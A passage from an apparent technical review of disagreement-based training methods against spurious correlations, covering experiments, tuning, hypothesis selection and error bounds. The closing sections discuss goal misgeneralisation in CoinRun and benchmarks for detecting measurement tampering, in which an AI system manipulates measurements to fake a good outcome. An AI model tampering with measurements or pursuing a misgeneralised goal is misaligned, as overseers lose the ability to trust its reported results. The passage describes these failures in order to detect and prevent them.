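| ViT, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50, labels and resistance to small image changes | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

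Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. The largest drop was for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, from 70.5% to 49.4%, though the lower figure has a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered much more than the disagreement loss. D-BAT never beat ERM by more than about 6 points, and DivDis was less accurate than ERM with seven of the ten networks. ERM was also sensitive to the choice of network, and its accuracy was almost 15 points lower with its second-best network than with its best.

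On Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, ERM did badly with every network. Disagreement training more than doubled worst-group accuracy with the label-pretrained ResNet-50. The best network also depended on the method. The label-pretrained ViT reached 57.2% with D-BAT but only 22.7% with DivDis.

Accuracy on ImageNet predicted these results poorly. The MAE network was the most accurate on ImageNet but was never the best here, and DINO, the third most accurate, failed with DivDis on both datasets. But Benoit and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for every network, so some failures may come from unsuitable training settings rather than unsuitable features.

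A developer without target labels can't run this comparison directly. A partial substitute is to mask the backgrounds in the source photographs and test which candidate networks can still learn the labels. The developer must know what to mask, and the test shows only that a network can learn the labels from the animal, not that disagreement training will lead it to do so.

### When the unlabelled data change the best network

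The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this by using D-BAT with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose structure does not reflect how pixels are arranged, and with ResNet18, which detects local patterns.

Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five to create the true labels. They then took two other ways of labelling the images, which Atanov, Filatov and colleagues had discovered in *Task Discovery* (2022). MLPs learn one especially readily and ResNet18 the other, so each acts as a shortcut for one network. Benoit and colleagues adjusted the two shortcuts to match more closely what each network learned from the training data.

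The training set had about 12,000 images, and both shortcuts matched the true label on all of them. An MLP trained by ERM should therefore learn the MLP shortcut, and a ResNet18 should learn the ResNet18 shortcut. Benoit and colleagues kept this set fixed and built two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images each. In one, the MLP shortcut was wrong on every image and the ResNet18 shortcut was wrong on half. In the other, these proportions were reversed. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy in per cent on held-out images like the unlabelled ones, where guessing gives 50%.

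| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP shortcut always wrong, ResNet18 shortcut wrong on half | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| MLP shortcut wrong on half, ResNet18 shortcut always wrong | 55.4 | 77.0 |

If D-BAT's first hypothesis is wrong on every unlabelled image, contradicting it gives the true labels. If it is wrong on half, contradicting it everywhere corrects those mistakes but introduces as many new ones. The relevant mix rate is therefore between the intended rule and whatever the first network learned, which may not be the spurious feature the developer had in mind.

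As Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one unlabelled set into the other, one network's accuracy rose steadily while the other's fell. The effect was smaller when they replaced the MLP with a ViT. The ViT scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

These datasets were designed to produce the reversal, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary data. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not test it, because its loss and joint training make such an experiment harder to design.

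### Using more than two hypotheses

Pagliardini and colleagues hoped that a set of hypotheses spread across all the solutions that fit the source data would include one close to the correct labelling. If so, adding hypotheses should help. The 20 heads that Lee and colleagues trained on points in a plane support this idea, but they were all straight-line classifiers, and a neural network can represent far more functions than these.

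Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra hypotheses could make up for a worse network. For each method and dataset, they trained up to five hypotheses with the second-best network. The table shows the accuracy of the best hypothesis in per cent, using worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC.

| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
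| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

None of the changes was large enough to matter. D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth hypotheses on Waterbirds-CC each scored about 45%, well below the second. This fits the earlier calculation that, with two labels, a third hypothesis can't contradict both of two hypotheses that already disagree.

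DivDis did worse with many more heads, such as 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the problem is averaging the penalty over all pairs. In their version of the objective, the source losses are summed while the penalty, with weight α, is an average over pairs. Each of K heads appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the weight on its average penalty is

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2\alpha}{K}$$

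Because the disagreement loss is averaged over all pairs of heads, the pairs that include any given head have a total weight of α with two heads, but only α/32 with 64. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads would barely change the average. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising only the pair that disagrees least. Raising α in proportion to the number of heads might also help, but they don't report testing either change.

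Lee and colleagues did find a benefit from extra heads on the four-picture collages. Four heads reached 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing, compared with 66.5% and 62.5% for two. This is compatible with the Waterbirds-CC result because the collages contain four separate rules, while Waterbirds-CC was built around two. A developer who suspects only one spurious feature has little reason to train more than two hypotheses.

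### Shared or separate networks

DivDis shares a network between hypotheses, so adding one takes much less compute than in D-BAT, which trains a separate network for each. However, sharing a network can limit which features the hypotheses use.

Final layers can use only the features that the shared network passes to them. Pagliardini and colleagues, criticising the gradient-penalty method of Teney and colleagues, warn that if a fixed, pretrained network has discarded a feature, no hypothesis built on it can recover that feature. The problem should be less severe for DivDis because it keeps training the shared network, so the disagreement loss can lead that network to restore a feature. The shared network must still represent both the animal and the background, whereas separate networks can each specialise in one.

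In the collage experiments, the effect of sharing weights depended on the loss. Lee and colleagues report that 16 separate models trained with the gradient penalty reached 72.1% accuracy on house numbers, while 16 that shared weights reached only 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Sharing cut the number of parameters from 54,304 to 3,904. DivDis's four heads did much better despite sharing weights, though they had the advantage of unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently.

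Separate networks can be of different types. Benoit and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, so that the set depends less on any one inductive bias. For example, a developer could pair a ResNet with a ViT, but would still need a way to choose between the hypotheses.

### Joint or sequential training

DivDis and ACE train their hypotheses jointly, while D-BAT trains them in sequence. Sequential training best suits separate networks, because updating a shared network to train the second hypothesis would also change the first, which is meant to stay frozen.

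For a fixed amount of computation, sequential training leaves less for each hypothesis. When Daniels and colleagues compared the methods, they gave each D-BAT network half of the total training passes and half the batch size. If the target images don't change during training, a developer can save some computation by storing the first network's predictions on them instead of recomputing them at every step.

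Sequential training also lets a developer stop after two hypotheses and add a third later. Joint training fixes the number from the start, but either hypothesis can still unlearn a mixture of features it learned early on. Freezing the first hypothesis is less risky when one feature is clearly simpler than the other, while joint training with DivDis or ACE is more promising when the two are about equally simple.

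### Tuning without target labels

Choosing settings by accuracy on labelled target data undermines a method meant for developers who don't have such data. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on source data was a good guide for tuning DivDis on datasets where the spurious correlation has some exceptions. Daniels and colleagues found no such relation when the correlation is complete, in which case a classifier that uses only the background gets every source photograph right.

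Two other differences between the experiments may also help to explain the contrast:

- Lee and colleagues varied the weights on DivDis's two penalties over a thousandfold range on Waterbirds. Very large weights may damage source and target accuracy together, which would produce a correlation even if source accuracy were little help in choosing between reasonable settings.
- Daniels and colleagues measured how well the two heads had learned both rules, while Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the intended label only.

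Daniels and colleagues recommend the total validation loss, which can distinguish hypotheses that source accuracy can't because it includes the disagreement loss on held-out target inputs. In the earlier example with 100 target photographs, suppose both hypotheses give their preferred labels a probability of 0.95 and ACE's lower bound is 0.2.

| What the two hypotheses use | Source loss | ACE's loss on target data | Total |
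|---|---|---|---|
| Background and background | 0.10 | 6.09 | 6.20 |
| Background and animal | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The source loss is the same for both pairs, but the total clearly favours the second.

Daniels and colleagues give the disagreement loss a weight of 1 during validation, whatever weight they used in training. If they used the training weight instead, a model trained with a very small weight could look good despite a high disagreement loss, because that loss would barely count. They also hold ACE's bound fixed when comparing other settings.

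A weight of 1 is harder to justify for the other methods, whose losses can favour false disagreement. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results when they used the total to select D-BAT models, so they switched to source accuracy. In their tests under complete correlation, they used source loss to decide when to stop training D-BAT but still used the total to choose its settings, which may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage.

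### Choosing ACE's lower bound

To set ACE's bound, Daniels and colleagues look for the highest value that doesn't substantially increase validation loss.

They vary the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind of conflict, which can't be more than half of the total. The second bound matters for datasets such as CelebA, where one kind of conflict is rare. They then smooth the validation losses across the grid of bound values to reduce the effect of random variation between runs.

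It is hard to decide what counts as a substantial increase. Daniels and colleagues call their threshold ad hoc because they set it knowing the true mix rates and test results. They describe it in one place as the 20th percentile of the validation losses and in another as 20% of the range of those losses.

These rules can select different bounds. In the 100-photograph example, where the true mix rate is 0.2, the losses at bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are 0.21, 0.21, 2.17, 3.15 and 3.74. A cut-off 20% of the way from the lowest loss to the highest is 0.92, which correctly selects a bound of 0.2. Keeping only the best fifth of the settings would leave one of the five, and random variation could make that one 0.1. Both rules also depend on which bounds the developer tries. Plotting the losses and looking for a clear jump may be as reliable as either rule, but it still requires many training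 runs.

### Starting values

Daniels and colleagues tuned the learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and disagreement weight. They found that only the best disagreement weight varied substantially between datasets, so a developer with limited computation should tune it first. The starting values below come from the experiments in this and earlier sections. A disagreement weight that works in one implementation may not work in another, because some average the penalty differently.

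| Setting | Starting value | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network | For photographs, a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels, plus one alternative | The network can't learn the source labels when the suspected spurious feature is masked |
| Number of hypotheses | Two, or one for each suspected rule | Extra hypotheses copy earlier ones or are unsure about most target inputs |
| D-BAT's weight | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Too high: source accuracy falls. Too low: the second hypothesis copies the first |
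| DivDis's mutual-information weight | 10 for images and 1,000 for text, in the original code | The heads give almost identical labels, or probabilities near 0.5, on target inputs |
| ACE's weight | 1 to 3 for images, 6 for text | The disagreement loss stays high on held-out target inputs |
| ACE's lower bound | 0.1, reached gradually from zero | Total validation loss jumps when the bound rises |
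| Learning rate with the AdamW optimiser | 10⁻⁴ for images, 10⁻⁵ for text | The source loss falls very slowly or fluctuates |

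## Selecting a hypothesis and using the disagreement that remains

After training a set of hypotheses, a developer can pick the one that learned the intended rule, which requires some information beyond the source labels. Alternatively, the developer can keep the whole set and treat disagreement as a warning that the source labels don't determine the answer.

### Labelling the inputs on which the heads disagree

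In DivDis, the first stage trains the heads to make independent predictions and the second chooses between them. Lee and colleagues choose as follows:

1. For each target input x, add up the differences between the heads' predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads.
2. Ask a person to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
3. Measure each head's accuracy on those m inputs and keep the most accurate head.

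Suppose one head has learned the animal rule and the other the background rule.

| Target photograph | Animal head's probability for "cow" | Background head's probability for "cow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Camel on grass | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two heads differ most on the cow on sand, so the person labels it first. The label is "cow", so the animal head is right and the background head is wrong, and the person selects the animal head. Labelling either of the first two photographs would not have helped, because the heads agree on both.

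One label is less reliable if the better head has learned its rule imperfectly. If that head is right on 80% of the inputs where the two disagree, labelling one of those inputs at random identifies it 80% of the time, and taking the majority over five labels identifies it 94% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most of their image and text experiments, but one was enough to find the better head on MNIST–CIFAR.

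However, the inputs on which the heads differ most aren't a random sample of their disagreements. If most of these inputs are blurred photographs, for example, the head that does best on them may not be the best overall.

The developer can instead label target inputs chosen at random. Labelling can then start before training finishes, but many of the labels will fall on inputs where the heads agree. If the animal and background rules conflict on 25% of the target photographs, the developer needs 11 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict. If they conflict on 2%, the developer needs 149. On MNIST–CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that random labelling worked with 32 labels.

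With both strategies, the developer can only label inputs that have already been collected. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies how this restriction affects the number of labels needed to train linear classifiers. For some distributions, reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A learner that could make up its own inputs would need a number of labels that grows only with log(1/ε). For cows and camels, making up an input could mean pasting a cow onto a picture of sand.

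### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using a few target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. One trains by ERM on the source data plus examples that break the correlation. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network by ERM and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. DivDis with 4 target labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

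DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two finished heads, which is a single yes-or-no decision, whereas refitting a layer means estimating many weights. But DivDis had also trained on a large set of unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not use. The result shows that unlabelled data can replace many labels when it contains examples where the relevant features conflict. However, DivDis did not need to know which examples belonged to the rare groups, and the other methods did.

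### How many random labels guarantee the right choice

An appendix to the DivDis paper bounds the number of random labels needed to choose the best of K heads. Let Δ be the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. The best head wins if every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples can stray from its expected value, gives

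$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le 2K\exp\left(-\frac{m\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

for m labels. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2\left(\ln 2K + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

In the earlier set of 100 target photographs with 25 conflicts, Δ is 0.25. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 141 labels for two heads and 214 for 20, so ten times as many heads require only about 50% more labels.

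The bound is conservative. In this example, 11 random labels would be enough, because a single conflicting photograph in the sample is enough to select a perfect animal head. The formula also requires many labels when Δ is small, but choosing the second-best head then does little harm. The bound doesn't apply to DivDis's usual strategy, which picks the inputs to label instead of drawing them at random.

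### Looking at what each hypothesis uses

A person can sometimes choose a head without any target labels. Grad-CAM, a visualisation method, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to a source image from MNIST–CIFAR on which both heads gave the same label. One head's map highlighted the digit, and the other's the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was to classify vehicles could choose the second head from this one image, and six more images were just as clear.

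Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison for datasets that record where each object is. A program could then check whether a head's map falls on the cow or on the grass.

Joined images are an easy case because the digit and the vehicle occupy separate regions. A map is less useful if the two features occupy the same pixels, as an object's colour and shape do. It is also less useful for a feature with no particular location, such as the brightness that misled Leask and colleagues' tank detector.

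For that detector, a person can instead look at the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most. The first classifier labelled one "tank" and the other "forest", and the second classifier did the reverse. The photographs would show a bright forest and a dark tank. From them the person can tell which classifier is right, as they could from two labels, but they may also see what the wrong classifier has learned. The developer could then collect more photographs of tanks on dark days.

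The feature that separates two photographs is harder to recognise when they differ in many ways. A few more pairs would help, because the feature a classifier relies on should recur while the accidental differences change.

### Why averaging can be worse than choosing

Averaging an ensemble works well when most of its members are right on any given input, but a pair trained to disagree often has one good hypothesis and one that follows the wrong rule.

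For the cow on sand in the table above, the two heads give "cow" an average probability of (0.90 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475, so the average label is "camel". This matches the background head's label because that head is slightly more confident. If it were more confident on every conflicting photograph, the average would make the same mistakes as the background head, while choosing the animal head would avoid all of them.

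When Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT on Camelyon17 with unlabelled tissue from a hospital other than the test hospital, the better hypothesis was 88.8% accurate and the average of the two was 85.9%. On Office-Home with art as the unlabelled data, the average was more accurate, at 54.5% against 51.7% for the better hypothesis. Office-Home has no planted spurious feature, so the two hypotheses probably made more ordinary mistakes that averaging could correct.

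### Weighting the hypotheses

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, propose a compromise between averaging and choosing. Their method, HyRe, gives more weight to heads that do well on a few target labels. If Lₖ is the total loss of head k on those labels, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

and the prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. For classification, the loss is the number of mistakes, so each mistake multiplies a head's weight relative to the others by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. With an animal head and a background head, both start at 0.5. After one label for a cow on sand, the animal head's weight is 0.73. After three such labels it is 0.95.

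Counting mistakes protects the method from a bad label. If the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.999 but someone has mislabelled the photograph "camel", cross-entropy loss would multiply the head's weight by 0.001. Lee, Williams and colleagues found that reweighting was less accurate with cross-entropy.

Dividing every Lₖ by a small number before computing the weights makes HyRe behave almost like choosing a single head. In a test on reward models, which score a language model's answers, this version gained only 0.02 percentage points as the number of labels rose from 1 to 20, while the standard weights gained one point, from 92.7% to 93.7%. Extra labels therefore helped more with the softer weights, although the difference was small.

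Choosing which inputs to label mattered less for HyRe than for DivDis. After 40 labels, average accuracy was 88.8% with random inputs, and 89.0% and 89.8% with two methods of choosing them. HyRe used 100 heads, and a single label is unlikely to separate them as cleanly as it separates a head that classifies by the animal from one that classifies by the background.

Each head in HyRe adds its output to that of a fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads different without rewarding disagreement during training. In a test with five input dimensions, all five were positive in one source class and negative in the other, so many boundaries fitted the labels. The target inputs included every combination of signs, and a random boundary determined their true labels. HyRe was more accurate than *fine-tuning* (training the network further) when there were few target labels, but fine-tuning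 was more accurate when there were more.

The same crossover occurred on Camelyon17, where reweighting beat fine-tuning with 4 or 8 labelled patches but lost its lead as more became available. Reweighting raised the ensemble's accuracy on the new hospital from 71.5% to 75.2%, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.3 points, so the gain is uncertain. DivDis reached 90.4% on this benchmark, but it trained on unlabelled patches and HyRe did not. The experiments also differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that which heads are available matters more than how a developer weights them.

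### When no hypothesis has learned the rule

Selection can't recover a rule that no hypothesis learned. If two heads both use the background, they both label a cow on sand "camel", so choosing either one gives the same wrong label. Weighting the heads doesn't help either, because with two labels, if the heads agree, their weighted average gives the same label. This is why choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds-CC raised worst-group accuracy by barely a percentage point.

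HyRe has the same limit. On four other real-world datasets, of online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs, reweighting the heads did no better than averaging them equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads could not express the right behaviour.

Labels for the most disputed inputs can hide this failure. With two heads and two possible labels, one head is right on every disputed input, so the better one always scores at least 50%. Even if both heads were guessing, the better one would score about 60% on average over 16 disputed inputs, so a score like this doesn't show that the chosen head is useful. Labelling a few random target inputs as well gives an estimate of its accuracy on all the target data, including the inputs that both heads get wrong.

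### Disagreement as uncertainty

The average of 0.475 for the cow on sand is a poor basis for a label, but it correctly indicates that the photograph is ambiguous. Each head alone is confident. A developer who keeps both heads can refer such photographs to a person instead of accepting either answer.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT's disagreement extends to unfamiliar images. They trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data. They then blended a zero and a one in the proportions

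$$t \cdot \text{one} + (1-t)\cdot \text{zero}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2$$

The image is a normal zero at t = 0 and a normal one at t = 1, so the networks should be confident at these two points and unsure elsewhere. Ordinary pairs were unsure only near the middle, where the image was half zero and half one, and were confident about the strange images at t < 0 and t > 1. D-BAT's pairs were unsure about the strange images as well as those near the middle. All the pairs were about 99% accurate on normal digits. D-BAT's uncertainty varied a lot between runs, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to the many ways two networks can differ.

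The second test used five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as source data and the other five as unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks and showed them images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five labels a probability above 0.9, although the labels were not meant for these images. Networks that used dropout, which switches off units at random, to produce a range of predictions did the same. For the D-BAT ensembles, most of the top probabilities were below 0.7.

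D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes than the ordinary ensemble, scoring 91.2% compared with 92%. Dropout scored 90.4%. The loss seems acceptable for a system that can ask for help, but the evidence is limited. Pagliardini and colleagues published histograms of the probabilities but did not report how many unfamiliar images a given threshold would catch.

### Detecting new classes

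A target set usually contains familiar inputs as well as new ones, and disagreement on the familiar ones causes false alarms. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, try to limit disagreement to inputs from new classes. Their example is a hospital that classifies X-rays during the week and checks the week's unlabelled images for a new disease.

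Their method starts from a classifier that already works on the known classes:

1. Make several copies of the classifier and pick a different label for each.
2. Assign that one label to every unlabelled input, and train the copy on these inputs together with the correctly labelled source data.
3. Stop when accuracy on held-out source data is highest.
4. Flag an input if the average difference between the copies' predicted probabilities exceeds a threshold.

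Suppose the unlabelled photographs include llamas. One copy trains with every unlabelled photograph labelled "cow", and another with every one labelled "camel". No source photograph contradicts either label for a llama, so both copies learn their assigned labels for llamas quickly. An ordinary cow on grass looks like hundreds of source photographs labelled "cow", so the second copy takes much longer to learn to label it "camel". If training stops early, the copies agree about cows but disagree about llamas.

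Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the inputs form separate clusters of similar size. In their experiments, the method also worked when the sizes were unequal. The table compares three copies trained this way with an ordinary ensemble of five. AUC here measures how well the scores separate new-class images from familiar ones. The false-alarm columns give the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of new-class images.

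| Known classes and new classes | AUC, ordinary ensemble | AUC, Țifrea and colleagues | False alarms, ordinary ensemble | False alarms, Țifrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 31% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes each | 0.80 | 0.89 | 61% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100, fifty classes each | 0.78 | 0.81 | 65% | 59% |

On a set of medical tests, average AUC was 0.91, a clear improvement over the 0.85 of the best competing method. But on CIFAR-10, catching almost every image from a new class would still mean flagging 43% of the images from familiar classes. A hospital with too few staff to check that many false alarms would probably have to accept missing more cases.

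The unlabelled set must also contain at least a few examples of the new class, so the method suits a weekly check for an outbreak better than a search for a single odd image. In these tests, half of the unlabelled images belonged to new classes. The method also performed well over a broad range of other proportions.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A developer may want to know whether a whole batch of inputs has changed in a way that could make a classifier fail. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) uses *constrained disagreement classifiers* for this. A second classifier is trained to still predict the source labels while disagreeing with the original classifier on the new batch.

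If the batch comes from the source distribution, the second classifier can disagree with the original only rarely without losing source accuracy. The developer can measure how much disagreement is normal by repeating the training on held-out source batches of the same size. Suppose that in 95 of 100 source batches, the two classifiers disagree on at most 4 of the 50 photographs. If they disagree on 13 of the 50 in the new batch, the source labels probably constrain the original classifier's answers there less than usual.

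A classifier trained to tell old photographs from new ones would also detect changes that don't matter, such as slightly different lighting, even when every plausible rule still gives the same answer. The disagreement test is meant to ignore such changes, although a flexible second classifier could still use the lighting to disagree with the first.

### Bounding the error on new data

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar second classifier, the *critic*, to estimate how inaccurate the first could be. The *disagreement discrepancy* between classifiers f and g is how much more often they disagree on target data than on source data:

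$$\Delta(f, g) = P_T\left[f(x) \ne g(x)\right] - P_S\left[f(x) \ne g(x)\right]$$

Let y* be the true labelling, which must be the same rule in both distributions. A classifier's error rate is how often it disagrees with y*, so its target error is

$$\epsilon_T(f) = \epsilon_S(f) + \Delta(f, y^*)$$

The last term is unknown because the target data has no labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic g trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible, and assume that

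$$\Delta(f, y^*) \le \Delta(f, g)$$

The developer then measures the source error and the discrepancy on fresh samples of n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\epsilon_T(f) \le \hat\epsilon_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f, g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where the hats mark measured values. Take a background classifier with no source errors and a critic that has learned the animal. If the rules conflict on 25% of target photographs, the measured discrepancy is about 0.25. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.039, so the bound is about 29%. The true error is 25%.

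The bound that motivates D-BAT has the same structure but requires the second hypothesis to fit the source data as well as possible. The bound discussed here allows a critic to disagree with f on some source inputs but penalizes the critic for each disagreement.

The assumption can fail if the critic is too weak. If it can't recognise animals, it may be unable to disagree with the background classifier, and the bound would be about 4%. A critic that is too flexible can push the bound to 100%, as with D-BAT's bound.

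Rosenfeld and Garg therefore favour simple critics, such as linear classifiers that use the features of an existing network. They argue that if no simple critic can disagree much with the classifier, it is more likely that the classifier is accurate than that the true rule is very complex. This is reasonable if the network's features still contain what the true rule needs, but simplicity bias may have led the network to discard information about the animal.

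Marchant and colleagues point out that the bound's accuracy also depends on how well the critic maximises the true discrepancy. If the critic's training loss is a poor substitute for that discrepancy, the critic may miss disagreement it could have found, and the developer would then underestimate the possible error.

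## Uses in language models and reward learning

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers often train these systems with rewards, and a reward can fit several goals just as a label can fit several rules. If what people want and what they reward always match during training, a system may learn to pursue either, and its developers would see no difference in its behaviour until it met a situation where the two differed.

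In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied *goal misgeneralisation*, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

### The CoinRun game

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Only the coin brings a reward. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

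This is another case of complete correlation, with rewards instead of labels, and exceptions to the correlation help here too. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them elsewhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

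### Aligned AI's result

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report that Aligned AI's ACE agent learned to seek the coin without receiving any reward in the new levels. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train the agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, recording which situations bring a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, and save images from the first 50 time steps.
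3. Use ACE to compare these images with the training data and produce two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other to reward getting the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each function and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

They also trained a "prudent" agent, which skips the question and maximises the average of the two functions.

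| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent beat the policy of always moving right by less than 4 points, so it probably collected most of its coins by running into them as it moved right. The ACE agent beat that policy by 16 points. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

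The ACE agent trained on levels like the test levels and the standard agent did not, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Giving another agent the same extra training with the "go right" reward would have tested this. Armstrong and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between training runs. They don't report how often an agent trained on the true reward in such levels would get the coin either, so it is unclear how many of the ACE agent's failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters.

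The result appears to have no published independent replication, though an author of the original CoinRun study told Armstrong and colleagues that their scoring method was reasonable. The version of ACE that produced the result was proprietary, and Daniels and colleagues did not test their published classifier version on CoinRun.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard CoinRun agent request help when it was uncertain. The agent did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself, a result that matters for anyone attempting a replication.

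Trinh and colleagues trained controllers to decide when to request help. A controller that saw the game images requested help on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that saw only the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably did not represent the coin. Reward hypotheses built on those features could not learn to seek the coin, however strongly a developer rewarded disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ACE the images.

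### Detecting measurement tampering

*Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the appearance of a good result without achieving it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing ways to detect this. Each contains trusted examples, whose measurements are always accurate, and harder untrusted examples, whose measurements may be misleading. The task is to distinguish outcomes that are actually good from those that only appear good.

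The rules "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good" both fit the trusted examples. Daniels and colleagues used the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones as target data, ignoring the untrusted measurements. They trained ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets, using CodeGen-350M for Diamond in a Vault and Pythia-1B for Generated Stories.

In these datasets, a good outcome always comes with good measurements, so the rules can conflict only when the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. ACE therefore trained one head to answer "good" on the selected examples and a second head to answer "bad". The second head should learn the real outcome, so the developer can choose between the heads without target labels.

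The metric was the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), the same metric as the AUC in the X-ray test. Here it measures how often a real good outcome scores higher than a fake one. Suppose three real outcomes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The real outcome scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

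The table gives the ranking, averaged over 8 random seeds.

| Method | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that uses the separate measurements | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | Within 0.01 of the probe | Second, well above the baselines |
| DivDis | Below ACE, above the baselines | Further below ACE, above the baselines |
| Two baselines | Lowest | Lowest |

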